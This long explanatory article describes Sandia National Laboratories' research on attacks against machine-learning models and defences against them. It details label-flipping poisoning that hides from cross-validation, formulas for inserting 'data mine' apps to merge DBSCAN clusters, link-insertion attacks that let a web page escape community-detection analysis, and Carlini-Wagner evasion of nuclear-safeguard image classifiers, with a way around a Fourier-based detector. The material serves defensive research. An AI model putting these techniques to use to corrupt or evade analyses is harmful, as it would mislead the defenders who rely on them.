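# Sandia National Laboratories' research on adversarial machine learning and robustness

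## Why Sandia studies attacks on machine learning, and how the work is funded

Sandia National Laboratories is a United States research center for national security. Along with Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, it serves the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. A subsidiary of Honeywell International has run Sandia under contract since 2017, when it took over from a subsidiary of Lockheed Martin. Besides nuclear weapons, Sandia's staff work on satellites, radar, hypersonic flight, the power grid and the detection of chemical and biological threats. Since 2013, some of them have also worked on adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning models and defenses against those attacks.

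All users of machine learning have to accept some errors, but Sandia's analysts also face adversaries who want to cause them. Sandia researcher Kegelmeyer (2014) wrote in *Counter Adversarial Data Analytics (CADA)* that the laboratory depends on data analysis, that its adversaries want to undermine that analysis, and that often the only available data are data those adversaries can influence.

Two recent projects show how common it is in Sandia's work for an opponent to supply part of a system's input without breaking into anything. One, described in Sandia National Laboratories' *Laboratory Directed Research and Development 2024 Annual Report* (2025), looks for foreign influence campaigns in social media posts, some of which the campaigners wrote. The other, described in Sandia National Laboratories' *Laboratory Directed Research and Development 2025 Annual Report* (2026), uses radar and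 a trained classifier to find man-made objects under dense trees. Whoever hid an object has some control over how it looks to the radar. Neither project studied attacks on the software.

Kegelmeyer (2017), in *Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning*, points to research showing that an outsider can copy a publicly available model by querying it, then study the copy in private for weaknesses. Keeping the model secret offers only limited protection, because an attacker may reverse-engineer it or steal it over a network. Kegelmeyer therefore treats adversarial machine learning as a branch of vulnerability assessment, extending the long-established search for flaws in hardware and software to the algorithm itself. A recurring cartoon in the article shows sheep with the rule "IF (white AND fuzzy) THEN <Harmless>". The rule contains no programming error, but it would classify a wolf wearing a fleece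 as harmless.

The work grew out of one researcher's habit of breaking their own models. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kegelmeyer (2023) recalled doing this constantly and deciding in 2013 to study the mistakes formally. Kegelmeyer could cite six relevant papers in 2013, compared with about 400,000 by February 2023. According to the same slides, optimization, graph analysis, signal processing and statistics can all have algorithmic weaknesses, and national security missions use all of them. Most of Sandia's published work, however, concerns classifiers.

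### How a classifier learns, and how its builders check it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. In an example from Kegelmeyer's slides, the program takes a row of measurements and returns a weight for each possible class: 0.69 for a defect, 0.15 for a camera defect, 0.11 for no defect and 0.05 for a white defect. A classifier can be a decision tree. Each branching point in the tree compares one measurement with a cut-off (for example, it checks whether measurement 44 is below 0.32375) and sends the input left or right, until the input reaches a leaf, which determines its class.

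A learning algorithm, not a person, chooses those cut-offs from training data, which are past examples that each carry a label giving the supposedly correct answer. Test data are the examples the finished model is applied to afterwards, and users care about its accuracy on these. Kegelmeyer named two assumptions behind this procedure, either of which an adversary can attack: the test data resemble the training data, and the training labels are right. Researchers have long known that the first often fails even without an adversary, because the world changes, and they have built methods to cope. People question the second less often.

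Much of Sandia's early work used ensembles, which are collections of models that vote. Kegelmeyer explained their appeal by comparing three kinds of model: a single "sage" trained on all the data, "experts" each trained on a different subset, and "bozos" each trained on a tiny fraction. The experts' combined vote beats the sage, and the bozos' combined vote beats the experts'. The usual explanation is that models trained on different data make different mistakes, and a majority vote cancels many of them. The models are usually decision trees, and in the common version, called bagging, each tree trains on its own random resampling of the examples.

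Builders also need to estimate a model's accuracy before they use it, and the standard method is cross-validation. They split the labeled data into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. The average score normally slightly overestimates the model's accuracy on new data. Practitioners therefore expect the cross-validation score to be highest, the ensemble's accuracy on test data to be a little lower, and a single tree's accuracy to be lower still. Kegelmeyer remarked that these expectations have held so consistently that people rarely examine them.

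Cross-validation, however, depends on correct labels, because it compares the model's answers with labels from the same collection that trained it. If an attacker has changed some of those labels, the score may make a good model look poor or a ruined one look fine.

### Sorting the attacks

The first of Sandia's two published groupings reflects that possibility by sorting attacks according to what the adversary wants. Kegelmeyer proposed it in 2017, noting that the field had no agreed way to classify attacks.

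In a quality attack, the adversary makes a model score badly in the defender's own checks, whether or not its real accuracy suffers. The defender may then shelve a useful tool or waste months trying to repair it. In a confidence attack, the model's real accuracy collapses but the model still scores well in the checks, so the defender deploys a bad model and trusts it. In an evasion attack, the adversary wants the model to give a chosen answer for one or a few particular future inputs.

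The grouping is useful because it covers the defender's beliefs as well as the model's performance. A confidence attack is dangerous because nobody notices it. If cross-validation revealed an equally large drop in accuracy, the attack would do much less harm, since the defender would not deploy the model. Sandia's label-tampering experiments produced attacks of both kinds.

By 2023 Kegelmeyer was instead sorting attacks by method, using four verbs. These match fairly well with the terms now in common use, which come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST published the current edition of its terminology in March 2025 as *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*.

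| Kegelmeyer's term | What the attacker does | Examples | Nearest NIST term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subvert | Changes the training data, or the model itself | False labels; hidden triggers in a network | Poisoning |
| Evade | Changes an input to the finished model | Altered images | Evasion |
| Reveal | Draws sensitive information out of the model | Recovering training data; copying the model | Privacy attack |
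| Apply | Uses machine learning to do harm | Deepfakes; finding toxic chemicals | None that fits |

Revealing is the least obvious of these. In Kegelmeyer's illustration, a face-recognition system is trained to recognize ten people, and an attacker has the name of one of them but no photograph. The attacker submits a meaningless image, and the system gives every name a weight of 0.10. The attacker then alters the image repeatedly, keeping the changes that raise the weight for the chosen name. The weight climbs to 0.30, then 0.60, then 0.85. By then the image resembles the person's face, so the attacker has recovered private training data while using the system only as its makers intended.

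The row for "apply" has no NIST equivalent because NIST classifies attacks on AI systems, and a forger using a deepfake generator is attacking people. NIST does have a category for misuse of generative models, but it concerns users who get around a model's built-in restrictions. NIST also discusses at length prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. Kegelmeyer's four verbs, presented in March 2023, don't cover it separately.

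The two Sandia schemes define "evasion" differently. In 2017 it covered any attempt to get a chosen result for a chosen input, including by tampering with the training data. In 2023 it covered only changes to the input, which is also how NIST uses the term, so such tampering would now count as targeted poisoning. The quality attack has no class of its own in NIST's scheme, which distinguishes loss of service, wrong outputs, and leaks of private information, but not whether the defender's tests are accurate. A confidence attack by label tampering would fall under poisoning that aims at a general loss of performance. Kegelmeyer's older terms are therefore still worth keeping, even if few people outside Sandia use them.

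Kegelmeyer also kept a heading called "other" for unusual attacks from outside researchers. One targets neural networks that can stop early on easy inputs. It crafts inputs that prevent this, so the network still gives the right answer but takes longer. Another makes a language model summarize the news with a slant. When asked about a lion that had escaped from a South African park, the model called it "badass" or "disgraced", depending on the sentiment the attacker had chosen. A third adds correctly labeled examples to the training data, away from the records the attacker wants, which makes those records comparatively unusual and therefore easier to extract. This attack uses subversion to reveal data, which shows that an attack's method is distinct from its goal.

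Kegelmeyer also listed topics that fall outside adversarial machine learning. Generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces fakes and a second learns to spot them, are a way of training models and involve no attacker, despite the name. Much of what people call "adversarial training" is also a way of training models without an attacker.

### The research fund behind the work

Most of Sandia's money comes from sponsors who want a particular job done. A research topic with only six papers has trouble attracting such a sponsor, and the national laboratories have a fund for cases like this, called Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD). Congress authorized the fund, and the Department of Energy sets its rules. According to Sandia, the department wants the fund to keep the laboratories scientifically strong, prepare them for future missions, and support high-risk research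 that might prove valuable. Sandia's leadership sets priorities within those limits and divides the money among basic disciplines, applied work for its main mission areas, and strategic initiatives, which range from short exploratory projects to large "Grand Challenges".

The fund is a small part of the budget but not a small sum.

| Fiscal year | Total | Share of Sandia's costs | Projects | New projects | Median project |
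|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $257.4 million | about 5.0% | 572 | 308 | $406,000 |
| 2025 | $260.6 million | about 5.1% | 536 | 260 | $445,000 |

Sandia's formal research on adversarial machine learning began with an LDRD project called Counter Adversarial Data Analytics, or CADA. According to Kegelmeyer, it started in April 2013, halfway through the fiscal year, with $1.25 million for a year and a half and staff from two sites and five divisions. Its budget of about $830,000 a year was roughly twice that of the median project a decade later, even before adjusting for inflation. It was still much smaller than the Grand Challenge project that developed miniature solar cells, which cost $13.6 million.

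CADA's stated aim was to find general, quantitative principles for defending data analysis and turn them into practical methods. The team studied three kinds of defense. Robust methods keep working on tampered data, predictive methods try to anticipate the adversary's next move, and dynamic methods keep changing the model to make it harder to attack. In the slides, Kegelmeyer credits nine colleagues then at Sandia and five who had left. The team coordinated with three other LDRD projects, named HostWatch, Alert Triage and MaLAdE.

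By June 2014, fourteen months in, the team had delivered four conference papers, released a plotting program called Toyplot as open-source software, and briefed several US intelligence agencies more than once. It had also helped to bring in "Killer Rabbit", a one-year, $500,000 project funded by an outside sponsor that Kegelmeyer did not identify. The fund is meant to work roughly this way, with Sandia paying for a speculative idea until somebody with a mission wants to pay for more of it. The outside project was worth two-fifths of what Sandia had put in, and it arrived before CADA was due to end.

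The funding is harder to trace after that. On the original schedule CADA would have finished around the end of September 2014, and Sandia issued a technical report on it in 2015. Kegelmeyer's 2017 article again acknowledges support from the LDRD program, without naming a project or a sum. That support could have been for a successor project or for CADA itself, whose results the article uses. In 2023 Kegelmeyer wrote that he had been "funded consistently" since 2013 for work on counter-adversarial data analytics, and that he had spent a tenth of each working year since 2014 advising the US government on the subject. This is good evidence that the work never stopped, but it does not show who paid for it. LDRD was not the only source, since Sandia's later projects for the energy sector had other funding.

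The emphasis has shifted in the fund's recent annual reports. In the 2024 report, the project closest to adversarial machine learning studies whether a user should trust a given prediction. The team, led by Mike Reed Smith, compares the geometry of the training data with that of each new input. It checks whether similar examples appeared in training, whether the input lies near a border between classes, and whether the model is extrapolating. Inputs that do badly on these checks get a low trust score and a closer look. This test might catch some evasion attempts, but Sandia National Laboratories presented it as a way to judge reliability in general. The only link to attacks is a remark that the team takes part in "red teaming" of machine-learning systems, which means attacking them on the owner's behalf to find their faults.

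In the 2025 report, Sandia National Laboratories named artificial intelligence as one of eight "hot topics" and said its focus on trusted AI tools sets its AI research apart. One example is an experiment on people who used an algorithm to analyze seismic data. Those who could adjust its settings often steered it toward their own mistaken assumptions, then trusted it highly because its results matched their views. Another hot topic, "digital assurance", maps how intelligent adversaries could attack, but the targets are the digital controllers inside weapons, satellites and infrastructure. No project title in the report's contents list refers to attacks on machine-learning models, and none of the highlighted projects closest to practical use is about such attacks.

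Sandia may still be studying attacks on machine learning. The 2025 report describes only about a hundred of that year's 536 projects, and many of Sandia's entries in the public record have a title but no abstract. The published work is therefore only part of what the laboratory has done, and the size of that part is unknown.

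## Poisoning: tampering with training labels, clusters and networks

Sandia's most fully described experiments concern poisoning, in which an attacker changes the data used in a model or an analysis to make the results wrong. Between 2013 and 2018, its researchers poisoned labeled training examples, a collection of Android apps, and a network of linked web pages. Each time, they also built a defense that used machine learning to look for the tampered items.

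### Flipping labels

The label experiments used 500 training samples from product-inspection data, with roughly equal numbers marked "pass" and "fail". Kegelmeyer flipped some of the labels, trained an ensemble of decision trees on the altered data, and compared its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on separate test data.

When Kegelmeyer changed randomly chosen labels, the result was a mild quality attack. Nearly 200 of the 500 labels had to change before the ensemble's accuracy on the test data dropped noticeably, but its cross-validated score began falling at once and kept falling almost linearly until half the labels were wrong.

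Kegelmeyer then changed the attack slightly, so that the attacker grouped similar training samples into clusters and flipped every label in one cluster before moving on to another. Accuracy on test data now fell almost in a straight line from the start, while the cross-validated score stayed fairly flat. After 100 flips the real accuracy was about 60%, but the cross-validated estimate was still around 90%, which makes this a severe confidence attack. The ensemble also did no better than its average single tree, presumably because all the trees were learning the same false labels.

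A hypothetical example shows why the two scores differ. Suppose the 500 samples form ten well-separated clusters of 50, each with a single true label, and the learner always gives a cluster the label that most of its training samples have. An attacker flips 100 labels.

| Illustration: 100 of 500 labels flipped | Cross-validated accuracy | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 80% | 100% |
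| Two whole clusters | 100% | 80% |

If an attacker scatters label flips across the clusters, about ten of the 50 labels in each cluster are wrong. Most are still right, so the learner classifies every new sample correctly. Its cross-validation accuracy is only 80%, however, because a fifth of the held-out labels are false. If the attacker instead flips every label in two clusters, the learner misclassifies new samples from both, but cross-validation finds no errors because the held-out labels in those clusters are wrong in the same way.

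The example also suggests why the real ensemble could withstand nearly 200 random flips. At that point 40% of the labels are wrong, but the true label still has a majority in most clusters. The example doesn't explain all the damage from the clustered attack, since it implies a real accuracy of 80% and Sandia measured about 60%. Flipped clusters may have also caused the model to misclassify neighboring samples, although that should have lowered the cross-validated score too. Alternatively, the test data may have contained a disproportionate number of samples resembling the flipped ones.

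In the abstract of the talk *Adversarial Label Tampering in Machine Learning*, Kegelmeyer called cross-validation "actually deceptive" as an estimate of performance under tampering. The clustered attack requires little expertise. The attacker must be able to see the training data and change the labels, but needs no knowledge of the learning algorithm. Getting that access is harder, and Kegelmeyer described the adversaries in this research as well-prepared outsiders or insiders.

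The CADA team, whose project produced these experiments, invented many other label attacks. One flips the labels of the statistically most significant samples, which lowers accuracy faster and with fewer flips. For regularized least squares, a standard way of fitting a linear model, the team found an attack that it could prove was the worst possible. Kegelmeyer also reported that tentative attacks can help the defender, so an adversary has to put in real effort, and that ensembles protect against attacks tailored closely to one model with little extra effort from the defender.

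### Finding and repairing false labels

The team's main remedy was ensembles of outlier measures. An outlier measure scores how badly a record fits in with the others. For example, a part marked "fail" among dozens of nearly identical parts marked "pass" would get a high score. Many such measures exist, and they flag different records as odd, so the method combines several. Kegelmeyer illustrated it with two displays of the same kind, one showing data with no tampering and the other showing data with 15% of the labels changed.

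The defender corrects each label that the method flags as false, then trains the model on the repaired data. With only two classes, this means switching "pass" to "fail" or the reverse. But every false alarm makes a true label false, so an inaccurate detector could add to the errors the attacker introduced.

Kegelmeyer claimed only that the method "can help remediate some attacks". It would probably work best against scattered flips, which leave each false label surrounded by true ones. When an attacker flips a whole cluster, the false labels agree with their neighbors, so a measure of local fit would detect far fewer of them. The team was also working on a statistical test to distinguish random labeling mistakes from deliberate ones, which would have helped a defender decide whether to look for an attacker.

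*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018), a paper from outside Sandia, also proposes finding and replacing suspicious labels to defend systems that learn from data from untrusted sources.

### Building bridges between clusters

An attacker can poison a clustering program by adding records, but there are no labels to flip because the program groups records by similarity alone. In *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*, Crussell and Kegelmeyer (2015) added records to attack AnDarwin, which Crussell had helped build to detect plagiarized Android apps. Plagiarists copy a popular app and collect the advertising revenue themselves, and the slides cite an estimate that this causes losses of 14%.

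AnDarwin's builders had collected 265,000 apps from 17 online markets. The program represents each app as a set of features that stand for the kinds of code it contains. It compares two apps by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either. It then groups the apps with the clustering algorithm DBSCAN. If a group contains apps by more than one developer, some of them are probably copies. The builders had designed AnDarwin to detect copies even when they were disguised to look different from the originals, but they had not considered attacks on the clustering itself.

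DBSCAN has two settings. The first, T, is the lowest similarity at which two apps count as neighbors. The second, MinPts, is the number of neighbors, counting itself, that an app needs to be a "core point". A cluster starts at a core point and takes in all its neighbors. If any of those are core points, it takes in their neighbors too, and so on. A chain of intermediate apps can therefore link two apps in the same cluster even if they have nothing in common.

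The attacker builds such a chain on purpose by picking two clusters and adding a series of artificial apps, each just similar enough to the next for DBSCAN to merge the clusters. Crussell and Kegelmeyer call these apps "data mines".

The number of mines is easy to work out when the apps at the two ends have equally many features and share none. Each mine replaces a fraction x of the first app's features with features of the second. Two successive apps in the chain then have a similarity of (1 − x)/(1 + x). The attacker wants the longest steps that DBSCAN will accept, so sets this equal to T, which gives x = (1 − T)/(1 + T). Crossing the gap takes 1/x steps, and the last one lands on an app that already exists. The attacker therefore needs

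(1 + T)/(1 − T) − 1

mines. With T at 0.8, for instance, that is eight.

This formula holds when MinPts is 2 or 3. In *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit, Supplementary Material*, Crussell and Kegelmeyer handle larger odd values by spacing the mines more closely, so that each has enough neighbors. The square root of T replaces T in the formula when MinPts is 5, the cube root when MinPts is 7, and so on. If one app has many more features than the other, the attacker first adds a series of increasingly large mines, starting from the smaller app, each up to 1/T times the size of the one before.

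A defender can force the attacker to use more mines by changing the settings. Raising T from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the number needed from 8 to 18. Leaving T at 0.8 and raising MinPts to 5 increases it to about 17, plus up to ten more to make the ends of the chain into core points. But both changes make AnDarwin worse at detecting plagiarism. A higher T excludes copies whose makers altered the code a little more. A higher MinPts excludes small groups. At a setting of 5, for example, a developer's app and three copies of it could no longer form a cluster by themselves. The 273 clusters on which Crussell and Kegelmeyer tested their attack contained 1,394 apps, or about five each on average, so AnDarwin could miss many real cases of plagiarism.

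Crussell and Kegelmeyer tried several rules for choosing which clusters to merge first, and reported in a short companion paper that even a small number of merges greatly reduced the accuracy of plagiarism detection. Accuracy falls quickly because merging two unrelated clusters of five apps falsely marks 25 pairs as suspected plagiarism, and merging a third cluster of five adds 50 more. No bridge accidentally merged an extra cluster, because Android apps have so many possible features that unrelated ones rarely resemble each other. In a denser dataset, such accidents might make the attack take less effort.

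Crussell and Kegelmeyer called this a "confidence attack", a term Kegelmeyer used in 2017 to mean nearly the opposite. Their attacker wants the defender to lose confidence in AnDarwin and either abandon it or waste time on false alarms. That aim is closer to that of a quality attack, except that here the clusters really have become worse.

The attack is plausible because AnDarwin works on what Crussell and Kegelmeyer call "found data". Anybody can submit an app to a market, and the analyst knows little about what the clusters would look like without the attacker's apps. The mines also don't need much functionality. Crussell and Kegelmeyer point to the difference between analyzing a program and running it, which suggests that an attacker could pad an app with code that never runs.

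The defense again uses outlier measures, this time as inputs to a classifier that separates real apps from mines. The defender attacks one part of the data to create known mines, trains the classifier on that part, and applies it to the other. The defender must guess how many merges the real attacker has made, but the method worked as long as the guess was below the true number, even far below it. Training on as few as five merges led to near-perfect recovery.

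Those results came from attacks that merged clusters in random order. When the attacker started with the clusters containing the most original apps, accuracy fell much faster, and the repair became less stable as the number of merges increased. In all these tests, the defender trained on the attacker's rule for choosing clusters. Crussell and Kegelmeyer acknowledged that a real defender would be unlikely to know that rule, and they left testing a defender without that knowledge to future work.

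### Hiding in a network

A later study, *An Example of Counter-Adversarial Community Detection Analysis* (Kegelmeyer, Wendt and Pinar, 2018), did test a defense on attacks that were not in its training data. It came from an LDRD project on network analysis that Kegelmeyer lists separately from CADA in *Machine Learning Retrospective*. The study took its problem from earlier Sandia work on supply-chain risk, in which analysts studied networks of companies' web pages and the links between them. Some facts about a page are not very informative on their own but become so when many pages in the same group share them.

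The team started from the home pages of four businesses connected with ham radio and followed links outward to build a network of 208 pages and 594 links. To simulate a weak sign of risk, they marked pages as "hot" or "cold". A hot page counts as 1, a cold one as −1 and an unknown one as 0. The Louvain algorithm divides the network into communities, which are groups of pages with more links among themselves than chance would produce. A community's temperature is the average value of its pages, and the analyst investigates the hottest communities first.

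A page can therefore escape attention by getting Louvain to put it in a colder community. *Counter Adversarial Graph Analytics* (Kegelmeyer, Wendt and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. A hot page belongs to a community of six hot and two cold pages, whose temperature is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. It adds links to a community of one hot and six cold pages, and Louvain moves it there. The page is as hot as before, but its new community has two hot and six cold pages and a temperature of −0.5.

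The study assumed an attacker who knows exactly what data the analyst will collect and how the analysis works. This attacker can only add links from a single page to others, which takes almost no effort and looks normal on the web. The attacks differ only in the order in which they add the links.

| Attack | Which links come first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | No useful effect on average |
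| Stratified random | Cold pages, then unknown, then hot | Slow cooling, then warming once the cold pages run out |
| Cold and lonely | The same, but starting with cold pages that have few links | Slightly better than stratified random |
| Greedy pessimal | Whichever link lowers the temperature most, after trying them all | The best attack, but too slow for large networks |
| Stable structure | The coldest of the groups that Louvain never splits up | Almost as good for the first links, then warming |

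The stable structure attack exploits Louvain's randomness, which produces slightly different communities on each run. The attacker runs Louvain many times to learn which pages always stay together, then links to the coldest of those groups. This is the most worrying of the five attacks in practice because it remains feasible on large networks. Its later warming hardly matters, since an attacker would stop after a few dozen links to avoid detection.

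In one run of the stratified random attack, a page belonging to the radio maker Kenwood began with a community temperature of about 0.4. After about 20 added links, its temperature had dropped to −0.43, the average for all pages in the network. It reached its lowest point, about −0.7, after 140 links, by which time the page had linked to every cold page. Single runs vary a good deal, so to compare the attacks the team averaged over 2,000 runs of Louvain, 20 versions of each attack, and every possible attacking page.

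The defense again used an ensemble of decision trees, this time to distinguish inserted links from original ones. Its features included how many triangles a link formed with other links, how often Louvain put the link's two ends in the same community, and how much their communities differed in temperature. The defender then deleted every link the ensemble flagged. The team withheld the number of links each page had, which would have made detection unrealistically easy because an attacking page always had at least 20 and most others had few.

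Such a detector is difficult to train when there is only one network. The usual approach, training on some links and testing on the rest, fails because links that meet at the same page share information. The team therefore generated 100 synthetic networks that were statistically similar to the real one but had different links. They inserted 20 links into each, trained the detector on these networks, and tested it on the real one. They used eight pages as attackers to limit computation.

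Detectors trained on one synthetic network at a time did poorly. Pooling all 100 networks helped, as did correcting the imbalance in the training data, where original links outnumbered inserted ones by almost 30 to 1. The team corrected it with SMOTE, a method Kegelmeyer co-invented that creates artificial examples of the rarer class.

Even the best version worked reasonably well only when the defender had trained it on attacks from the page that was attacking, and it generally failed otherwise. Kegelmeyer and colleagues noted that a defender who already knows which page is attacking may not need the rest of the analysis. In the one exception, a detector trained on attacks from an Adobe page also worked for Kenwood's French site, and vice versa. The team suspected that the two pages played the same role in the network, perhaps as hubs or bridges, but had not investigated. If so, a defender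 might need to guess only the attacking page's role, which would be much easier.

Attacks from four of the eight pages had essentially no effect, so the analysis's vulnerability seems to depend heavily on the attacker's position in the network. These results suggest a narrower claim than the team's conclusion that a determined adversary can easily subvert this kind of analysis with a few well-chosen links. The study also used only one small network with simulated temperatures. It measured temperature, although the team acknowledged in its 2017 slides that an analyst probably cares more about which communities rank highest. In the same slides, the team proposed future work in which several pages collude, which would make the attacker stronger.

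### Poisoning that targets one class

These experiments are now between eight and thirteen years old, but Sandia has kept using the label-flipping result, which was still the leading example of tampered training data in Kegelmeyer's 2023 survey slides. Other researchers had moved toward attacks that spoil a model's answers only in chosen cases. *A Brief Survey of Adversarial Concerns in Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Kegelmeyer, 2018) describes hidden triggers that an attacker plants through small changes to the training data. These triggers can survive when someone adapts the network to a new task. The 2023 slides also include an attack from outside Sandia that directly edits a trained face-recognition network. The altered network was 99.35% accurate overall, but it identified new photographs of Morgan Freeman as Scarlett Johansson 91.51% of the time.

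More recent work shows that simple label flipping can be just as selective. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a small neural network to identify vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. Relabeling 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the data) as cars made the network mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

A separate set of correctly labeled test data would have exposed Sandia's clustered attack. Dahme's test labels were correct, but the overall score still didn't reveal the problem because trucks made up less than 3% of the recordings. Misclassifying every truck would lower the score by less than three percentage points. A simple remedy in this case is to score each class separately.

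The result is less dramatic than it looks, because the attacker changed about a quarter of the roughly 182 trucks the network had to learn from. If the original network had recognized nearly all trucks, losing them should have lowered its overall accuracy by around 2.6 points. Dahme found no loss, so the network may have been bad at recognizing trucks to begin with. It could still have had high overall accuracy, since a program that always answered "car" would have scored about 84%.

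In Dahme's main defense, the data's owner computes a digital fingerprint of the whole dataset and signs it, and the training program won't start if anything has changed since. Unlike Sandia's, this defense doesn't try to judge whether a label looks wrong. It would protect against an insider who flips labels after the signing, but it wouldn't help AnDarwin, whose attacker submits the bad data through the same public markets as everyone else.

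## Evasion: fooling image classifiers and intrusion detectors

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only an input to the trained model, so signing a dataset does not prevent it. Sandia's published work on evasion covers computer networks and images of nuclear equipment. Its researchers mostly demonstrated attacks in the image work, while for networks they worked out how a defender should act when attackers adapt.

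### Nuclear inspectors and the Limbo images

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use their nuclear material and facilities only for peaceful purposes. The amount of material is growing faster than the agency can comfortably handle, so Sandia and others are developing image classifiers to help. A classifier could pick out surveillance frames that show a certain kind of container, or look for changes at a nuclear site in satellite images. An inspector who looked only at the flagged images would not see a container that the classifier had missed.

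Training images for nuclear safeguards are scarce because the IAEA keeps its own confidential and many others are commercially sensitive or bear on national security. In *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards*, Gastelum, Shead and Marshall describe Sandia's substitute, a public dataset called Limbo with one million computer-generated images and several hundred real photographs. It focuses on the cylinders that hold uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. The 30-inch type holds uranium enriched up to 5%, and the 48-inch types hold natural or depleted uranium.

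The team built 3D models of the cylinders and placed them in real panoramic photographs or in an artificial oil refinery, varying the lighting, the camera position and the amount of rust. Because software drew every image, it could label every object exactly. Some images contain "distractors", such as beer kegs and propane tanks, which a poor classifier might mistake for the cylinders.

Classifiers trained on Limbo did much better on artificial images than on real ones. Gastelum and colleagues measured precision, the share of flagged images that really show a container, and recall, the share of container images that the classifier flags. When they trained and tested ten networks on artificial images of 48-inch cylinders, precision was above 87% and recall above 85%. When they trained networks on artificial images of 30-inch cylinders and tested them on real photographs, precision was about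 28% and recall about 50%. Adding distractors to the training images raised precision to 58% but lowered recall to 35%, so the networks missed about two-thirds of the containers even without an attacker. However, the team was checking the quality of its data and had not tuned the networks for accuracy.

Gastelum and colleagues concluded from this gap that the networks must be relying partly on features that people ignore, since people easily recognize the cylinders in both kinds of image. An attacker who can find those features may be able to fool the network by changing them, without people noticing.

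### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Sandia's image experiments used a method that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017. It treats evasion as an optimization problem. The attacker looks for the change d that minimizes

‖d‖² + c·f(x + d)

The original image x is a list of pixel values, and d lists the amount added to each pixel. The altered image is x + d, and its pixel values must stay within the normal range. The first term, ‖d‖², measures the size of the alteration as the sum of the squared changes. The function f measures how far the model is from making a mistake. A common choice is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, with a floor at zero. The number c sets how much weight the attacker gives to causing a mistake relative to keeping the change small.

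A one-dimensional example shows what c does. Suppose f is 1 for the original image, and a change of size d lowers it to 1 − d. With c = 1, the total is smallest at d = 0.5, where the model still classifies the image correctly. With c = 2, it is smallest at d = 1, where the image reaches the border between two classes and a slightly larger change makes the model misclassify it. The attacker tries several values of c and keeps the smallest change that fools the model.

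Such changes can be invisible because an image has so many pixels. Limbo's images measure 720 by 720, or 518,400 pixels. A simple classifier might multiply each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, by either 0.001 or −0.001, add up the results, and report a container if the total is above zero. If an image scores 5, an attacker who knows the multipliers can shift every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score. Each shift has little effect, but together they lower the score by about 5.2, so the classifier no longer reports a container. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically change the score by less than 0.01. Real networks are far more complicated, but the same accumulation of small effects helps explain why they resist random noise but fail against a calculated change.

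To minimize the formula, the attacker normally follows the model's gradient, which shows how its scores respond to a small change in each pixel. This requires white-box access, in which the attacker can see the model's internal parameters. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, but that can be enough. In *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern*, a 2022 Sandia position paper, Wendt notes that other researchers have caused misclassifications without access to the gradient.

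### Deep Deception

Sandia applied the attack to nuclear images in two pieces of work that share the main title *Deep Deception*. In the first, a set of slides, Farley, Gastelum and Shead (2022) showed a model that correctly recognized a hyperboloid cooling tower, the wide-based kind common at power stations. After they added a nearly imperceptible pattern to the picture, the same model no longer detected the tower. They also warned that changing a single pixel can sometimes be enough.

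The second work is *Deep Deception*, an October 2023 report in which Farley and Katinas ran the Carlini and Wagner attack on a subset of the Limbo images. The model misclassified every image they attacked. They describe the model as highly accurate, so its ordinary errors would not explain this result, and they say that the human eye could not perceive the changes. They also succeeded with segmented images, which contain more than one object of interest.

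This attack usually succeeds against a network with no special protection, and the experiment's 100% success rate shows that pictures of uranium cylinders are no exception. The attacks were digital, meaning they changed pixel values before the image reached the model. *Evasion Attacks* (Farrell, 2023), a Sandia briefing for the Department of Homeland Security, contrasts these with physical attacks, such as sticking tape to a stop sign so that a network reads it as a speed limit sign. A physical attack must work on whatever picture the camera takes, so success with edited image files doesn't show that a painted or taped cylinder would also escape notice.

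Farley and Katinas also demonstrated a countermeasure based on the fast Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves make up broad areas of light and shade, and high-frequency waves make up fine grain and sharp edges. Most of the strength of an ordinary photograph is in the low frequencies, but an adversarial change often looks like faint static, which adds strength at high frequencies. A detector can therefore compare an image's spectrum with those of normal images and set the image aside if the spectrum looks abnormal, without identifying what the image shows or which class the attacker wanted.

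An attacker who knows about the check can make the change smoother by adding a third term to the formula to penalize high frequencies, then searching for a change that fools both the classifier and the detector. This may not weaken the attack much. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) noted in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* that attacks restricted to low frequencies had already proved particularly effective. Farley and Katinas state in their report's abstract that the check can detect attacks, but they mention no test there against an attacker trying to evade it.

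### How evasion defenses have fared

That omission matters because many defenses have worked only until somebody designed an attack against them. A well-known example is defensive distillation. As Farrell explains it, the defender trains one network in the usual way, then trains a second on the first one's output probabilities instead of firm class labels, to keep the second from overfitting. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, distillation blocked four earlier attacks, but the Carlini and Wagner attacks still succeeded 100% of the time with little increase in the size of the change to the input.

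Wendt wrote in 2022 that new attacks had quickly overcome most proposed defenses. In another study, which Wendt cites, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting altered inputs. The Fourier check is also a detection method. A year later, Farrell listed the main defenses. A defender can limit how many queries a user may send. Adversarial training adds correctly labeled altered examples to the training data. Feature squeezing removes unnecessary detail from an input and treats the input as suspicious if this changes the model's output too much. Farrell then warned, as Wendt had, that new attacks had quickly overcome most defenses, and added that a defense that works for one kind of model or task sometimes fails for another.

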